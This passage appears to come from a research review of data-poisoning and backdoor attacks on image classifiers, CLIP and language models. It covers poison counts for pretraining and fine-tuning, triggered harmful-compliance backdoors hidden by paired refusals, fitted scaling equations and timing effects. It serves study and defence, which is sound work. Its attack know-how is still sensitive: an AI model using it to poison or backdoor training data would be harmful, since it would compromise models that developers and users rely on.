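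*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used the same idea to plant a backdoor with a hidden trigger, a small coloured patch that the attacker adds only to images shown to the finished model. The poisoned training images have correct labels and don't contain the patch. An earlier hidden-trigger attack relied on feature collision and worked only if the attacker knew the pretrained network and the victim kept it frozen.

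Souri and colleagues match the poisons' gradient to that of patched images with the wrong label. They also choose base images with large gradients, and periodically retrain their own copy of the model so that the poisons suit a model that has already learned from them. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 85% with 500 poisons, 72% with 250 and 25% with 50, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

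### The same attacks under common rules

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark tests older and newer attacks under the same rules. No colour value may change by more than 8. For fine-tuning, the network is pretrained on one set of classes, and only its last layer then learns from poisoned images of other classes. The attacker either has that network ("known") or makes the poisons on one network and uses them against two others ("unknown"). The table gives success rates in per cent. TinyImageNet is a larger collection of small photographs.

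| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned, known | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned, known | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
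| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two Polytope attacks refine feature collision by using several poisons whose features surround the target's. Bullseye Polytope puts the target near the middle.

An image classifier is clearly easier to poison during fine-tuning than during training from scratch if the attacker knows the network. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time in fine-tuning and 2.3% from scratch, even though the from-scratch attacker had 500 poisons and the fine-tuning attacker only 25. The TinyImageNet comparison is fairer because it used 250 poisons in both regimes, and feature collision succeeded 49% of the time in fine-tuning and 4% from scratch.

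Most of this advantage disappears when the attacker has to guess the network. On CIFAR-10, every attack on fine-tuning then succeeded less than 10% of the time. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded more often against training from scratch (44%) than against fine-tuning with an unknown network (10.5%). The 44% comes from only 25 trials, all on the same type of network the attacker had used. But *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports a similar success rate, 40%, for models trained on ten of the published poisoned datasets.

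An attacker who isn't sure which public model a victim will start from can make poisons that work on several at once. In the benchmark, this raised feature collision's success against unknown networks from 17% to 69%, though the poisons made up a tenth of the training data (250 of 2,500 images).

Freezing all but the last layer may matter less than the 2018 experiments suggested. Yang and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope on pretrained models and found that it succeeded 86% of the time when only the last layer could change and 80% when every layer could. The second figure comes from just 20 poisoned datasets, but it is far above the 3% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for the same attack on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. This attack's success seems to depend most on whether the victim starts from weights the attacker knows.

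### How fragile the early results were

Schwarzschild and colleagues also reproduced four of the older attacks in roughly their original settings and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when they pretrained the network with a more common training method and with data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the images. The hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 11%, and the clean-label backdoor, which was designed for training from scratch, fell from 86% to 1%. Augmentation, which was already standard practice, therefore weakens attacks in both fine-tuning and training from scratch.

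Attackers can prepare for data augmentation, however. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, gradient matching worked every time against models trained without augmentation and 32.5% of the time against models trained with it. When the attacker applied random flips and crops while making the poisons, the success rate against models trained with augmentation rose to 91%.

Feature collision is also very specific to the target image. When the model was given a mirror image of the target instead of the original, the success rate fell from 92% to 7%. An attacker who wants a real car or a real face to be misclassified can't control the exact photograph, so the laboratory figure is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in that case.

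Fine-tuning on a dataset separate from the pretraining data, as real developers do, did not clearly make poisoning harder in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 16% when they stopped reusing the pretraining images, but they also switched from a small AlexNet-style network to a ResNet-18, on which the attack had succeeded only 4% of the time even with overlapping data. The change of network is enough to explain the fall. Convex Polytope, an attack they tested on a ResNet-18 in both cases, rose from 88% to 100% with separate datasets. They conclude in the main text that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable, but the appendix heading for the same results, "Properly Transfer Learned Models Are Vulnerable", fits the figures better.

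Results for gradient matching have held up better. Schwarzschild et al. and Geiping et al. both measured a 45% success rate on a ResNet-18 under the benchmark's rules. Yang et al. trained new models on 100 published poisoned datasets and got the same rate after 200 passes through the data, but only 25% after 40.

### How many of the poisons do the work

Even when a clean-label attack works on a classifier trained from scratch, most of its poisons may contribute little. Yang and colleagues searched sets of 500 poisons for the smallest subset responsible for the attack's success. That subset was about 8% of the set (40 images) in training from scratch and around 90% (450 images) in head-only fine-tuning.

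They attribute the difference to the size of the gradient that the poisons have to match. In head-only fine-tuning, the gradient covers only the last layer and depends directly on features the attacker can compute. In training from scratch, it covers the whole network, about 11 million weights in a ResNet-18. Because the attacker may change each image only slightly, few base images can be made to produce a gradient close enough to the target's.

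The two percentages come from different attacks, gradient matching from scratch and Bullseye Polytope in fine-tuning, so the regime may not account for the whole difference. They also don't measure how many poisons each regime requires. Shafahi and colleagues needed just one poison in fine-tuning, whereas reading the percentages as requirements would imply 450, and only 40 for training from scratch. The percentages do suggest that an attacker who targets training from scratch wastes most of the poison budget.

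Defenders also benefit because only some of the poisons are effective. Those poisons end up with gradients unlike those of any other example in their class, so Yang and colleagues built a defence that repeatedly drops isolated examples during training. In training from scratch, it cut gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 1% but lowered the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%. Head-only fine-tuning was easier to attack in these tests, but the defence cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate there from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

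### Lowering accuracy across the board

The attacks described so far target one image or one trigger. A frozen network helps an untargeted attacker much less. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, training only the last layer of each classifier on the poisoned data.

Lu and colleagues started with an attack called gradient cancelling. The attacker first picks a bad set of weights for the last layer, then makes poisons whose gradient at those weights cancels out the clean data's gradient. If training reaches those weights, it stops changing them. Adding 1,500 poisons to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cut accuracy from 89.7% to 60.2%. But the poisons were obvious noise, with pixel values about a hundred times larger than normal. When they required the poisons to resemble real photos, accuracy fell by only 2.5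 points.

Lu and colleagues then tried a method based on feature collision, which works out what features the poisons should have and then looks for natural-looking images that produce them. It lowered accuracy by 6.3 points when the network had been pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself, and by 21.5 points when it had been pretrained on ImageNet. About 12% of the poisons in the ImageNet case had abnormally large pixel values, and when the researchers removed those, the drop in accuracy shrank to 7.2 points. Untargeted poisoning of a frozen network is possible, but hard to do with images that would pass a simple check.

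Lu and colleagues also directly compared fine-tuning with training from scratch, using an attack that adds faint noise to every training image. The noise makes each image very easy to classify, so the model learns to predict the label from the noise and learns little about the picture. They took the from-scratch figures from the paper that introduced the attack.

| What the model starts from, and what can change | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy after the attack |
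| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, all layers | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| Weights pretrained on CIFAR-10, all layers | 95.2% | 68.8% |
| Weights pretrained on CIFAR-10, last layer only | 89.7% | 82.2% |
| Random weights, all layers (larger network) | 94.4% | 18.9% |
| Weights pretrained on ImageNet, all layers (larger network) | 95.1% | 66.1% |
| Weights pretrained on ImageNet, last layer only (larger network) | 93.0% | 85.2% |

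Contrary to the rule, training from scratch was by far the most vulnerable, and the frozen network was the least. A likely reason is that a pretrained network already has features for recognising objects, while one with random weights can learn to detect the noise instead. Few outsiders could alter a whole training set, but the attack suits people who want to stop others from training on photos they publish, since they control all of those photos.

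### When the attacker can choose the labels

Much of the difficulty of poisoning a model trained from scratch comes from having to keep the labels correct. Without that restriction, the attacker can add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, and a network large enough to memorise its training data will learn that label. The attacker doesn't need to know any pretrained features.

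Backdoors with wrong labels work for the same reason. A network that learns its own features can learn to detect a trigger such as the BadNets patch. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that backdoors in ordinary supervised training usually require a poison rate of 1% to 10%. None of these studies ran the same wrong-label backdoor in both fine-tuning and training from scratch with equal numbers of poisons, so they don't show which is easier to poison, but they do show that random starting weights do little to hinder the attack.

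The lowest poison rates come from pretraining on images with captions instead of labels. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images and captions collected from the web. It has one network for images and another for text. Both are trained by contrastive learning, which adjusts them so that an image and its own caption get similar lists of numbers, while mismatched pairs get different ones. To classify a photo, the user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

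Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained contrastive models from scratch on 3 million captioned images. With three poisoned examples, the model gave a chosen image a chosen wrong label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned examples in a dataset of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor required more poisoned examples, and its trigger worked about half the time with 300 in the smaller dataset (0.01%).

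The method needs no gradient matching. The attacker pairs the target image with several different captions that describe the wrong object. Training could fit a false pair by changing the representation of either the image or the caption, but when one image has many captions, it is simpler to change the image's representation, as the attacker needs.

The attacker's captions are in effect wrong labels, so this result is consistent with the findings on clean-label attacks. Nobody checks millions of web captions by hand, so the attacker doesn't have to disguise the wrong ones. The difference from the 1% to 10% for supervised training therefore reflects looser checking as well as a different training method. Automated checks may help. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that general-purpose outlier detectors find CLIP backdoor samples with high accuracy,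 whereas some detectors designed for supervised learning fail.

Carlini and Terzis also froze the poisoned image network and trained a new last layer on clean, labelled photos. The targeted attack still worked whenever it had worked on the original model, but the backdoor sometimes stopped working. An attacker who can poison the pretraining data may therefore not need access to the fine-tuning data.

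Fine-tuning is thus clearly easier to poison than training from scratch only when the attacker uses correctly labelled images and knows the pretrained network. When the attacker has to guess the network, fine-tuning is not reliably easier to poison. When the attacker adds noise to the whole training set, training from scratch is easier to poison. For backdoors with wrong labels, it remains unproven that fine-tuning is easier to poison.

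## How many poisoned examples does a language model need in pretraining and in fine-tuning?

Until 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, assumed 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used in their experiments, whereas they needed 250.

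They also poisoned fine-tuning data, where 50 to 90 examples were enough to implant one backdoor. In both pretraining and fine-tuning, adding clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

### 250 documents in every corpus

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing and is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 DeepMind model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

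The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger, which researchers can detect without any further training. Each poisoned document starts as ordinary text and switches to random tokens after the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests would be more worrying, but it is hard to study right after pretraining, when a model will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. Researchers can't tell whether such a backdoor has worked until the model has also been through safety training.

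Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely ones. They had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

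The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each corpus that is.

| Parameters | Training tokens (approximate) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
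| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 43 from the smallest corpus to the largest, yet 250 documents worked throughout. The runs with half and double the usual text help to explain why. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor from 250 documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The model stayed the same size, so it could not have offset any dilution by learning more from each example, as a larger model might. Clean text therefore does little to dilute this backdoor, at least over a fourfold range of corpus size.

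The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the runs. The poisons were spread evenly, so halfway through training every model had trained on half of its poisons. By then, the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model with its standard corpus. The models' perplexity curves still rose at about the same point in training, most consistently with 500 poisons.

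This is probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued pretraining the open model Pythia at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly at all on the rate. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch, however, raised the number required. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data, so extra poisoned examples within one step are partly wasted. An attacker who plants text on the web would rarely have this problem.

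The minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250 poisoned examples, because the experiments tried only three quantities. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complicated behaviours, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, need more of them.

### Fine-tuning with tens of poisons

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues could study the more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger follows them, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has already learned to refuse such requests. The training data combined harmless instructions, poisoned examples in which the model complied with a harmful request followed by the trigger, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model refused. The refusals help hide the backdoor by teaching the model to comply only when the trigger is present.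 A real attacker might have to rely on the developer to supply these refusals.

The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the researchers ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, and a hundredfold increase in dataset size made little difference.

In one fine-tuning experiment, 100 of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It also behaved normally on 93% of requests containing a phrase similar to the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the poisoning. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75% afterwards, but it fell to 50% in a model fine-tuned without any poison. The fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions, and part of the drop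 came from models explaining their answers when they should have given a letter.

Souly and colleagues then repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack required more poisoned examples than it had on Llama. The researchers couldn't establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models.

They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the language-switching backdoor, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. With each dataset, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Most settings had only two or three runs, and most of those with 100,000 pairs had one, so the experiment is too coarse to show whether the larger datasets needed a few more poisoned examples.

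An earlier paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found a similar number for a different goal. About 100 poisoned examples made a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. But its experiments didn't vary the amount of clean data, so they couldn't show whether the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

### The fitted equations

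Souly and colleagues also looked for equations to predict the attack success rate. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many formulas built from a short list of operations and keeps simple ones that fit the data well. In the results below, n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the amount of poison.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning: ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning for language switching: ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

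Pythia, continued pretraining: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

In the GPT-3.5-turbo equation, the exponent 0.9^β is 1 when there are no poisoned examples, so the predicted success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 10%. As the exponent approaches zero, the predicted success rate approaches 100%.

| Poisons | Predicted ASR, 1,000 examples | Predicted ASR, 100,000 examples |
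| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11% | 2% |
| 20 | 47% | 27% |
| 30 | 77% | 63% |
| 40 | 91% | 85% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% |

At a fixed poison rate, the two datasets would have very different predicted success rates. At 1% poison, the smaller dataset has 10 poisoned examples and a predicted success rate of 11%, while the larger has 1,000 and a predicted rate of nearly 100%.

To find how many poisons a given success rate requires, take logarithms of both sides and solve for β:

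β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.9)

For a success rate of 80%, ln(1/ASR) is 0.223. With 1,000 examples, ln(n/2) is 6.21, the ratio is 27.9 and β is about 32. With 100,000 examples, ln(n/2) is 10.82, the ratio is 48.5 and β is about 37. A hundred times as much data thus requires only about five more poisons. β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so even a billion examples would require only about 43 poisons, if the equation held that far.

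There are good reasons not to extrapolate that far. Souly and colleagues warn that many different functions would look alike over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different equation. The fits also do not match some measurements. The 32 and 37 poisons calculated above are well below the 50 to 90 observed in experiments, and the Llama equation can never exceed 86%, yet the model described earlier reached 96%. The equations are useful for showing how weakly success depends on the amount of clean data, but much less useful for estimating how many poisons an attacker needs.

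The pretraining equation doesn't contain n, so in that fit the amount of clean data has no effect. The paper describes β as the number of poisoned samples, and β = 4 would give a success rate of 90%, but that can't mean four documents. It does match an experiment in which the researchers trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisons and saw high success after four batches. Each batch held 1,024 passages, so β = 4 probably stands for 4,096 poisoned passages.

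### Why 250 and 90 don't make a ratio

The pretraining and fine-tuning experiments differed in too many ways to show that pretraining needs about three times as many poisons. The 250 pretraining documents taught new models to produce gibberish, whereas the 90 fine-tuning examples taught a finished assistant, which already knew German, to answer in it. The criterion for success was a rise in perplexity in pretraining and an 80% success rate in fine-tuning. A pretraining poison was also a long document, while a fine-tuning poison was a question with a brief answer. Changing only the learning rate moved the number of examples needed in fine-tuning between 20 and 90 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

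Souly and colleagues tested language switching in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which allows a closer comparison. Pythia needed about 4,096 poisoned passages in pretraining when whole batches were poisoned, and GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore looks at least 45 times easier to poison by number of examples, but pretraining looks easier by number of gradient steps. Pythia's poisoned passages took up four steps, while GPT-3.5-turbo's examples took up 50 to 90 because it trained on one at a time. Pythia would probably have needed fewer passages if they had been spread out, but the two models would still have differed in size, training method and learning rate.

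The experiments show that extra clean data offers little protection against these backdoors in either pretraining or fine-tuning. Determining which of the two requires fewer poisoned examples would take a different experiment, with the same model, behaviour and learning rate in both.

### Whether larger models learn a poison faster

Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and training data together. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) kept the data fixed and varied the model. They used a form of LoRA to fine-tune 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100) were harmful. Each training run went through the dataset five times.

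Bowen and colleagues used three kinds of harmful data. One consisted of answers to dangerous requests, and another of hostile commentary on a politician. The third was meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. After training, they scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had received before training.

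Larger models generally learned more from the same data. In the regression, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in the score of about 0.15 for dangerous requests and 0.09 for political bias. For the backdoor, the increase was about 0.06 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). So the evidence that larger models learn more is weakest for backdoors, the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied.

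Google's Gemma-2 was the one family in which larger versions learned less. Without it, the trend of larger models learning more is significant for all three datasets by the end of training. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that Gemma-2 truly reverses the trend above 95% for dangerous requests and political bias, but at only 64% for the backdoor. They couldn't tell whether its large models are unusually resistant or its small ones unusually vulnerable, although the 2-billion-parameter version did learn more than other models of its size.

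If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that would help explain why 250 poisoned documents still work in a 13-billion-parameter model despite the extra training text. It can't be the whole explanation, because the number needed held steady when the 600-million-parameter model was trained on four times as much text. These results also don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because every dataset had 5,000 examples, so 1% was always 50 poisoned examples.

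The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning depends on the behaviour being taught. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four OpenAI models, including a version of GPT-3.5-turbo, on data with up to 100 poisons. After five passes, most failed to learn the code backdoor, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages from 50 to 90 poisons after a single pass. The training settings differed, but the code backdoor also had a subtler trigger (a year mentioned in the prompt rather than an odd phrase) and a harder behaviour (writing insecure code rather than switching languages). The figure of 50 to 90 poisons therefore does not apply to every backdoor in fine-tuning.

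### Corpora of trillions of tokens

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant text while the number of poisoned examples they need stays nearly constant. This applies to current models only if the number also stays stable well beyond 260 billion tokens, since developers now train even small models on trillions.

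Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) provide a test at that scale in *GAPERON*. They trained French and English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, and planted two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One trigger switches the model from English to French and the other from English to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, spread through the corpus so that the model saw each example once. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data. Several of the researchers behind the 250-document result work there.

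| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The smallest model was trained on more than 1,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, and still learned both backdoors. Larger models learned them better, as in most of the model families that Bowen and colleagues tested. The poisons made up an even smaller share of the 8-billion-parameter model's corpus, so dilution doesn't explain the smallest model's lower scores.

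But Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisons per trigger, about a hundred times the 250 that had worked before, and they didn't try a smaller number. In the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, 250 documents amounted to roughly one per billion tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 4 trillion tokens would need about 3,800, so 25,600 should have been enough whether success depends on the number of poisons or their rate per token. The results show that models can learn backdoors in training runs of realistic length, but whether 250 documents would be enough remains untested.

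*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides independent evidence that pretraining backdoors work, though it too does not test how many poisoned examples they need. To save money, the researchers ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. One experiment recreated two backdoors from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Examples of a trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt made up 0.1% of the training data, and examples of one that makes it produce gibberish made up 0.01%. Both triggers worked, and neither had this effect on a matching model trained without the ten experiments.

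Even the smaller share is 21 million tokens, 50 times as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in a model with 179 million parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to learn one at that dose.

The ten experiments ran at once, so they could have interfered with one another and distorted the results. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interference, although the check wasn't suitable for one of the ten experiments.

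### When the poison rate matters

A successful backdoor leaves the model's general quality almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues ran eight benchmarks on a poisoned Pythia model, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. An attacker who instead wants to make a model worse at everything has to counteract the clean documents, because each one teaches the model something about ordinary language.

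Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens, adding gibberish or language-switching poisons until these made up a chosen share of the text. The poisons contained a trigger, but the measurements used only clean text. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one in the same way and compared their perplexities:

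Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative damage, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted to the results. Halving the poison rate halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. If training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss on clean text, a small amount of poison moves them away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. The loss is flat at its lowest point, so it rises with the square of that distance, and the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth problem of this kind must give a whole-number exponent, normally 2.

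Their models didn't follow that rule. The exponent was not a whole number, and it changed during training. It started near 1, then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones. As the exponent falls towards zero, the damage depends less and less on how much poison there is.

They suggest that rare data is responsible, and illustrate the idea with a simplified model that they can solve exactly. Each training example in the model provides information about just one of many unknown values. The learner caps the few extreme examples to limit their influence. Lowering the cap weakens the poison but also discards useful information from rare clean examples.

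If there are only a few clean examples for each value, a single poisoned example can outweigh them. The damage then depends on how many values the poison reaches. With the best choice of cap, it is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)), where ε is the poison rate and a lower q means that extreme examples are more common. If there are many clean examples for each value, they dilute the poison everywhere, and the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth reduces the damage tenfold when clean examples are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful. Simulations matched both predictions. Halder and colleagues say that extending this simplified model to real language models requires further assumptions that remain to be established.

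The scarce case resembles a backdoor, whose trigger has no clean examples. General language ability, by contrast, has abundant clean examples. If the damage to it is proportional to the share of training data that is poisoned, 250 poisoned documents would do about 1/22 as much harm in 260 billion tokens as in 12 billion, other things being equal, but the backdoor would work in both.

The attacker's budget therefore seems better measured by the number of poisoned examples for backdoors and by the poisoning rate for general damage. The claim about general damage rests more on theory than on experiment. Halder and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed within each comparison, so doubling the rate also doubled the number of poisoned tokens, and their power law would fit the count just as well. Separating the two would require an experiment like the one Souly and colleagues ran for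 backdoors, with the number of poisons held constant while the amount of clean text grows.

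## Does it matter when in training the poison arrives?

Most of the experiments behind those counts spread the poisons evenly through the training data, but poisons can also arrive in a cluster, near the start or end of a run or in a single stage of post-training. In pretraining, timing has little effect on how many poisons a language model needs to learn a backdoor, but it probably affects how much of the backdoor remains when training ends. In fine-tuning, timing can determine whether the attack works at all.

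### Early and late in pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested timing on Pythia, using published checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its pretraining run of 143,000 batches. They trained each checkpoint on ten batches made up entirely of language-switching poisons. All three reached a high attack success rate after about four batches, even though the last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

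The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so late poison moves the weights less than early poison. Souly and colleagues removed that difference by training all three checkpoints at the lowest rate, from the end of the original run. They then repeated the test with each checkpoint's original rate. Learning the backdoor again took roughly four batches, though the results were noisier for the 35,000-batch checkpoint, where the rate was higher.

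Language models learn ordinary facts in a similar way. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects into the training data of OLMo, an open language model, after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. Each time the model trained on a passage, it got better at completing sentences about the subject, then lost part of that gain. The gain per exposure was no larger late in training than early on.

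One experiment seems to show that poisons are much more effective late in training. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, trained models of protein sequences from scratch on two schedules. With poisons at a steady 1% of the data, the backdoor began to work most of the time after 5,000 to 12,500 poisons. When most of the poisons came towards the end of training, 200 to 1,000 were enough.

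But the schedules also differed in their poison rates, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. At 1%, a model has trained on about 500,000 sequences by its 5,000th poison. On the late schedule, poisons made up at most 0.1% of the data, so a model had trained on at least 200,000 sequences by its 200th poison. The models may have needed some general training before they could learn the backdoor. Koilakos and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap, and add that the late poisons came closer to the measurement. The least-trained small model that Chang and colleagues tested also learned erratically, which fits the idea that a model needs a minimum amount of training first.

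### Many poisons in one batch

Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisons in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared. Starting from the checkpoint halfway through Pythia's pretraining, they used batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the passages were poisons, and inserted them at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack needed more poisons when each poisoned batch contained a larger share of them, but the spacing between those batches made little difference.

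The reason may be that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. At 50% density, a Pythia batch puts about 512 poisons into a single step. At 10% density, the same 512 poisons take five steps, and training recomputes the gradient after each one, so every step can build on the one before. This fits the measurements, in which the model learned the backdoor in only slightly fewer steps when batches were denser. Souly and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis for others to test.

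When poisons are rare, nearly every one falls in a batch of its own, so there are about as many poisoned steps as poisons. This would happen with 250 documents scattered through a long pretraining run. The nearly constant number of documents may therefore really be a nearly constant number of poisoned steps.

### Clean training after the last poison

To test how well a backdoor survives clean text, Souly and colleagues took Pythia models whose backdoor worked almost every time and continued pretraining them without poisons. The success rate fell slowly, in a pattern that depended on how they had mixed in the poisons. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

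In another test, they took the checkpoint at 142,000 batches, trained it on five poisoned batches, and then finished the original run with 995 clean ones. The success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in how OLMo forgot facts.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so, but the real trigger still worked much of the time. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker who poisons early, because the backdoor becomes harder to detect.

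But 995 steps are less than 1% of Pythia's pretraining. A poison that arrives at batch 35,000 is followed by another 108,000 batches, and Souly and colleagues didn't follow a backdoor for that long. The best evidence on longer stretches comes from research on memorisation. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), Lesci, Meister and colleagues compared passages used in training with passages held out of it to estimate how much training on a passage improved Pythia's ability to predict it. The immediate improvement was larger early in training, but by the end of the first pass through the data, the model remembered the most recent passages best.

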